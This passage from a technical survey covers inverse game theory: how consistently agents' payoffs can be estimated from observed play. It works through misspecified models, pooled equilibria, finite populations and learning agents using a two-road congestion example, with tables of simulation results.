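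For long-run average rewards that are linear in k features, Alkır and colleagues reduce the entropy problem to minimising a convex function. Its variables are the k reward weights and two further sets of multipliers, which keep the population at its observed distribution. They derive a fixed step size for gradient descent and give a spanning condition under which the function is strongly convex on bounded sets, except along constant shifts in the multipliers.

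The same convexity can also give statistical consistency. Suppose the demonstrators play a noisy equilibrium at temperature 1. With exact statistics, the true weights minimise the function, and the spanning condition makes them the only minimiser. As the data grow, the function computed from estimated statistics converges to the exact one at each point. For convex functions whose limit has a unique minimiser, this is enough for the estimates to converge to that minimiser, as Newey and McFadden show in the equivalent case of concave maximisation.

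The spanning condition is restrictive, however. The multipliers take up 2(|S| − 1) dimensions, so the condition can hold only if k is at most |S|(|A| − 2) + 1. With two actions, this allows only one reward weight.

### Convergence experiments

Liao and colleagues test their estimator on simulated zero-sum games at temperature 2. They draw between 1,000 and 1,000,000 independent plays from the exact equilibrium and repeat each test 100 times. In one game, one player has four actions, the other has six, and the two reward weights are 0.8 and −0.6. The rank condition holds in this game, and the errors in the weights and the payoffs shrink at nearly the predicted rate of 1/√M.

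The earlier example, in which the equilibrium converges but the payoffs do not, uses a second game with six actions per player and six weights. The rank condition fails in this game despite its ten equations, and the algorithm returns one member of the estimated set, with κ = 1,000/M.

The results are less clear for a Markov game with four states, six steps, five actions per player and two weights. The table gives the mean errors over 100 repetitions, with the equilibrium error measured by total variation.

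| Sample size | Reward error | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

At a rate of 1/√M, the errors would fall by a factor of 3.2 between the first and last rows. The equilibrium error falls by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error falls by a factor of only 1.7, and it barely improves when the sample doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. Liao and colleagues conclude that the method is statistically consistent, but these figures would also fit a reward error that never reaches zero. One possible reason for such an error is the undetermined constant in Q that follows from their assumption of linear transitions.

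*Blind Inverse Game Theory* reports the slopes of its estimation errors on logarithmic axes, where a rate of 1/√M appears as a slope of −0.5. The main test uses random games with ten actions per player, five weights of total length 1, and temperature 2. Over 50 trials, the slopes are −0.49 for the weights and −0.48 for the temperature. In Markov games with eight states, they are −0.52 for the weights and the recovered reward and −0.54 for the temperature. Estimating the transition probabilities instead of knowing them changes the slope for the reward error only slightly, from −0.50 to −0.48. These tests draw the same number of independent samples in every state, so they avoid the problem of rarely visited states.

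Another test compares this method with least squares at an assumed temperature, using 10,000 plays.

| Temperature | Mean error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the length of θ known | 0.124 |
| Assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Assumed to be 1 | 0.503 |
| Assumed to be 4 | 1.045 |

Assuming a temperature of 1 halves the estimated weights in the limit, and assuming a temperature of 4 doubles them. Since the true weights have length 1, this leaves errors of 0.5 and 1 that more plays would not remove. These errors account for nearly all of the last two figures.

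The joint estimate is slightly more accurate than the estimate that uses the true temperature because it uses the true length of θ instead. This removes the error in one of five directions. If the errors were equally large in every direction, the total error would fall by a factor of √(4/5), to 89%, which matches the table.

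## Where estimates converge when the assumptions fail

The convergence proofs so far assume that the observer's model of the agents is correct. Chen and colleagues' likelihood method, for example, assumes noisy choices at temperature 1, a single equilibrium and infinitely many agents. If such an assumption is false, the estimate usually still converges, but not necessarily to the true reward. If it converges to a different reward, more data makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

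### The closest distribution

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave a general account of this limit, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber. Let g be the true distribution of a demonstration and f_ω the distribution that the model predicts. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood converges to

E[log f_ω] = E[log g] − KL(g ‖ f_ω),

where the averages are over g. The term E[log g] does not depend on ω, so maximising the likelihood eventually means minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) uses this argument to show that, under regularity conditions, the estimate converges to the ω with the smallest divergence if there is only one.

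The smallest divergence is measured between distributions of demonstrations, not between rewards, so a wrong model can match the data perfectly and still give the wrong reward.

The estimate's random error around its limit still shrinks like 1/√M, but the usual standard error can be wrong. Its formula assumes that the variance of the log-likelihood's derivative equals minus the average second derivative, which may not hold when the model is wrong. Suppose an observer fits an exponential distribution, whose mean equals its standard deviation, to waiting times with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. The usual standard error is then twice as large as it should be. The "sandwich" formula corrects this by estimating both quantities, but it doesn't measure how far the limit is from the truth.

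A gap between the two quantities is also evidence that the model is wrong. *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, Shalizi's review of White's later book, lists a test of their equality among the general checks. The test cannot detect the error when the only data is a single share of drivers on road A, because any share is a possible probability of a yes-or-no choice. The fitted distribution is therefore right, and the error lies in translating the probability into a reward.

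*Blind Inverse Game Theory* tests an estimator that receives only four of the five features on which the payoffs depend. As the sample grows, the estimated weights move towards those that best approximate the true payoffs, and the predicted policies move towards the true ones. But neither error need reach zero, because with ten actions per player, four weights generally cannot satisfy all 18 equilibrium equations, and the weights that come closest to satisfying them are generally not those that best approximate the 100 payoffs.

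The effect of a small flaw in the model on the estimate depends on the data. Suppose drivers follow the logit formula, except for 1% who choose a road at random. If the logit drivers take road A 70% of the time, ignoring the random drivers lowers the estimate of A's advantage by only 0.01. If the logit drivers take it 99.9% of the time, the estimate falls from 6.9 to 5.1. For a single agent, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) derives how far behaviour can depart from each standard choice model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also studies small changes in the policy and wrong parameters in the choice model.

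### Nash drivers read as noisy ones

Suppose b = 0.4 and c = 1, and the drivers play a Nash equilibrium. Then 70% take road A, and both roads are equally good. An observer who knows c but assumes noisy choice at temperature 1 attributes the uneven split to a preference for A. The estimate of b converges to log(7/3) + 0.4 = 1.247.

If the sample share is exactly 70%, the observer's 95% confidence interval with 50 drivers runs from 0.39 to 2.11 and just includes the true value. With 10,000 drivers it runs from 1.19 to 1.31.

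Observing more drivers from the same population would not reveal the mistake, because the fitted model predicts their split perfectly, but observing drivers under a known change in the payoffs could. Suppose a second population receives a subsidy of 0.2 for taking road A. In the Nash equilibrium, 80% of its drivers take road A, but the model fitted to the first population predicts 73%.

The observer might instead fit b to equal numbers of drivers from both populations. At the observed shares, A's true advantage is zero in each population, so the noisy model must assign both the same choice probability. The best fit is 75%, so b converges to 0.4 + log 3 = 1.50. With 1,000 drivers from each population, the ten-point difference between them, which the model cannot explain, is about five standard errors.

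Estimating the temperature as well solves the problem, because the two shares then imply b = 0.4 and a temperature of zero. Estimating the congestion cost c instead, with the temperature fixed at 1, hides the problem because b = 0.17 and c = −1.7 reproduce both shares exactly. The only sign of it is that the estimated congestion cost is negative.

The opposite error occurs when the observer treats noisy choices as imperfect Nash play. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) minimises the players' possible gains from deviating, much as the margin method does. If noisy drivers split 70 to 30 and c = 1, this criterion gives b = 0.4 when the true value is 1.247. The criterion allows small departures from equilibrium but does not model noise that depends on the payoffs. Consistent with this, each method in Chen and colleagues' comparison at entropy weights 0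 and 0.1 did better on the kind of play it assumed.

### Towns in different equilibria

Now suppose drivers like company, so that A's advantage is k(2p − 1) with k = 2.747. At temperature 1, a town can settle with 90% of its drivers on road A or with 10%. (An even split is also an equilibrium.) If an observer pools drivers from both kinds of town, with three-quarters from the 90% towns, the pooled share is

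0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and the estimate of k converges to log(7/3)/0.4 = 2.118. No town has a share of 70%, and the error matters for policy. In a 90% town, a toll on road A would have to exceed 0.28 before the high-share equilibrium disappeared and most drivers moved to B. The fitted model implies that a toll of 0.02 is enough.

If the observer pools the two kinds of town evenly, the share is 0.5 and the equilibrium equation becomes 0 = k · 0, so k is undetermined, as the stake is in matching pennies. In a sample, the formula log(p/(1 − p))/(2p − 1) usually still returns a number, but that number approaches 2 as p approaches 0.5, whatever the true k. Other values of k fit almost as well, however many drivers the observer records.

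If the records include each driver's town, comparing the towns' shares exposes the problem. Without town labels, the list of choices looks exactly like a sample from one population with a 70% share. Knowing only which pairs of drivers came from the same town would be enough to detect the problem, because both members of a pair would take road A 61% of the time, compared with 49% if their choices were independent.

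Neither comparison shows why the towns differ. Drivers with no taste for company would produce the same shares if b were 2.2 in some towns and −2.2 in others. A shock shared by all drivers in a town would also make their choices statistically dependent.

A looser equilibrium concept can accommodate pooled data. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues estimate payoffs from a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by departing from the recommended action. Any mixture of Nash equilibria of one game is a correlated equilibrium, so pooling data from them does not violate this model, but the data then constrain the payoffs less. If two hunters both choose the stag in 75% of plays and both choose the hare in the rest, every game in which matching is always better than mismatching fits equally well.

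### Testing whether markets can be pooled

Economists face this problem when they combine short records from many markets to estimate firms' policies. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, developed three tests of whether the same process generated the data in every market:

- The transition test compares each market's probabilities of moving between states with the pooled estimates. A version of it compares the firms' choice probabilities.
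- The steady-state test compares the fraction of time that each market spends in each state.
- The initial-state test pools the markets and checks whether the states they visit after a given start match the predictions of a single transition matrix. It suits many markets with short records.

Otsu and colleagues simulated a game in which two firms decide whether to be active in a market. They used two of the game's three equilibria. The table shows how often each test rejected pooling at the 5% level, with 40 markets and 20 periods.

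| Markets in one equilibrium / the other | Transition test | Steady-state test | Initial-state test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 90% / 10% | 16.0% | 45.5% | 26.0% |
| 50% / 50% | 44.6% | 89.0% | 36.5% |

The steady-state test is the most powerful because it compares fewer numbers, but it cannot distinguish equilibria that have different transitions if the time spent in each state is the same. Otsu and colleagues therefore recommend running the steady-state test first, then the transition test if the first does not reject.

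They also tested data from a 2012 study of the US Portland cement industry by Stephen Ryan, who assumed that the same equilibrium held in all 23 regional markets. For the years up to 1990, the transition test rejected pooling (p = 0.009), but the steady-state test did not (p = 0.33). When they grouped the markets by population, the transition test still rejected pooling at the 5% level for the large markets in those years, even after they allowed for two unobserved types of market (p = 0.046).

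Otsu and colleagues call these results suggestive because the sample is small. A rejection may mean that the markets are in different equilibria, that they are different games, or that the model omits a relevant difference between them. Otsu and colleagues also caution against dividing the data repeatedly until no test rejects, since the usual significance levels do not account for such a search.

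### Ten drivers instead of infinitely many

In a small population, each driver's own choice affects congestion. Suppose N drivers choose between the roads, and the congestion on each road depends on its share of all N, including the driver who is choosing. If X of the other N − 1 drivers take road A, a driver receives b − c(X + 1)/N on A and −c(N − X)/N on B. On average X = (N − 1)p, so A's expected advantage is

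b − c(1 − 1/N)(2p − 1).

The mean-field formula leaves out the factor 1 − 1/N. An observer who fits it with c known therefore overstates b by c(2p − 1)/N. With N = 10, c = 1 and p = 0.7, the error is 0.04. Recording more plays by groups of ten does not reduce this error, although sampling noise hides it at first. The standard error of b falls to 0.04 only after about 6,000 recorded choices.

The data from groups of ten contain no sign of this error, because a slightly higher b fits them perfectly. Comparing groups of different sizes could reveal it, but the difference is small. A true b of 1.207 gives a share of 70.0% in groups of ten and 69.4% in a very large population. The observer would need nearly 50,000 choices at each size before that gap reached two standard errors. Counting the drivers and using the exact formula is much easier.

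The error here is of order 1/N, while the usual bounds on mean-field approximations are of order 1/√N. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) separates two sources of error in its proof. Random variation in the other agents' actions contributes a term of order 1/√N, and the agent's own effect on the population contributes one of order 1/N. In the two-road example, the reward is linear in the share, so the random variation averages out of the expected advantage and only the agent's own effect remains.

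Errors can be much larger in games with many steps. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, study how much an agent can gain by deviating when N agents use the mean-field equilibrium policy. For a game of H steps with Lipschitz rewards and transitions, they prove an upper bound of order

H²(1 − Lᴴ) / ((1 − L)√N),

where L limits how much a difference between two population distributions can grow in one step. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with H. They also construct games in which the possible gain stays proportional to H unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ. For 50 steps, 2ᴴ is about 10¹⁵.

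In stationary games with N agents and discount factor γ, the gain has a proven bound of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N) if population differences do not grow from step to step. Without that condition, the worst-case gain falls no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.9, halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents.

These results measure how much an agent gains by deviating, not the error in an inferred reward. But when the gain is large, agents in the finite game may behave quite differently from the mean-field equilibrium that the observer fits, so the inferred reward may be far from the true one.

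### Drivers who are still learning

While agents are still learning, their choices do not come from an equilibrium, and the distribution of the data changes over time. Suppose b = 1.247 and c = 1, but drivers at first believe the roads are equally good. Each day they move their estimate of A's advantage a tenth of the way towards that day's actual advantage, then choose by the logit formula at temperature 1. The share on A is 50% on day 1, 60% on day 5 and 66% on day 10, and it approaches 70%.

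An observer who pools equal numbers of drivers from the ten days finds a share of 59.5%. If the observer treats this share as a noisy equilibrium, the estimate of b converges to 0.57, less than half the true value. Recording more drivers each day does not correct the error, but using data from later days reduces it. The estimate from day 10 alone is 0.95, and by day 30 the error is about 0.01.

An observer who knows the dates can easily see the trend. The average share rises from 55% over the first five days to 64% over the next five, a difference of almost four standard errors with 1,000 choices from each half. Without the dates, the same choices look like a sample from a stable population.

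The share can also look steady while drivers are still learning. If they moved their estimates by a thousandth of the gap each day instead of a tenth, the share would rise only from 50% to 50.3% in ten days, and the observer would infer that b is close to zero.

When the observer knows the learning rule, however, the early days are more informative than an equilibrium, because the observer can use them to separate b from c, which the equilibrium share alone does not allow. On day 2 the log-odds of taking A are 0.125, a tenth of A's advantage on day 1. The roads were equally crowded on day 1, so that advantage equals b, and b = 1.247. The log-odds on day 3 imply that the advantage was 1.185 on day 2, when 53.1% of drivers were on A, so c = 1.

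This calculation is sensitive to the assumed speed of learning. An observer who thinks drivers move a fifth of the way each day would infer from the same three days that b = 0.62 and c = −0.50, which would mean drivers like crowds. This wrong model tracks the later days closely and predicts a final share of 69.4% instead of 70%, so watching for longer barely reveals the error. A toll of one unit on road A would reveal it, because the wrong model predicts 38% of drivers would stay on A, but 54% actually would.

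### Inferring payoffs from learning

An and Du build a learning rule into the likelihood. In their method, DIML, agent i keeps a score Qᵢ for each of its actions. After every round the scores change to

(1 − α)Qᵢ + α uᵢ(·, a₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ(·, a₋ᵢ) lists what each action would have paid against the actions the others just took. The agent then usually chooses by the logit formula, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. A neural network maps joint actions to payoffs. For each candidate network, DIML computes the payoffs of actions the agents did not take, updates the scores, and calculates the probability of the next recorded actions. It then adjusts the network to make the whole trajectory more likely.

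An and Du's consistency theorem covers a simpler model with no memory, in which an agent's action depends only on the others' actions through a logit formula with known temperature. They apply the standard consistency theorem to independent draws from this model, under the usual assumptions: a compact parameter set, a continuous log-likelihood whose absolute value is bounded by a function with a finite mean, and a unique maximum of the expected log-likelihood at the true parameter. They prove separately that the logit probabilities determine the differences between an agent's payoffs, given the others' actions. Requiring each agent's payoffs to sum to zero over its own actions then determines the payoffs themselves.

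DIML's data are not independent draws from this model, because successive rounds of a learning trajectory are dependent and scores carry over from earlier rounds unless α = 1. The theorem's formula also relates an agent's action to the others' actions in the same round. As in the pseudolikelihood theorem, such rules can hold for every agent at once only in a potential game. This restriction does not apply to the learning model, where agents respond to earlier rounds.

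Treating each whole trajectory as one observation fixes the mismatch. If M groups of agents learn independently from the same starting scores for a fixed number of rounds, their trajectories are independent and identically distributed, even though the rounds within each trajectory are not. The standard consistency theorem then applies as M grows if the learning rule is correct and known, the parameter set is compact, the payoffs are continuous in the parameters, and no other parameter gives the same distribution of trajectories.

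An and Du tested DIML on simulated agents. In a game with four agents and five actions each, where a random neural network set the payoffs, DIML had lower errors than a method that estimates all 2,500 payoffs separately. They also tested it with three agents and seven actions, using congestion tolls and subsidies for a public good. There, a model given the form of the payoff rule brought the error in payoff differences close to zero, and DIML was competitive without that information. In games with 40 to 300 agents, the error in payoff differences became very small at every size, but predictions of joint behaviour under new learning parameters became less accurate as the number of agents grew.

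These experiments show that learning trajectories can reveal payoffs when the assumed learning rule is correct. When DIML assumed the wrong learning parameters in the four-agent game, its errors grew during training. None of the experiments tests consistency, because the published curves plot error against training progress rather than the number of trajectories.

An observer who can intervene needs to assume less about how agents learn. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal pays agents and sends them signals to learn their payoffs. The agents can use any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss relative to the best fixed action tends to zero. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) gives algorithms that learn payoff differences to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² samples. An observer with only recorded play cannot choose payments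 and has to rely on a model of how the agents learn.
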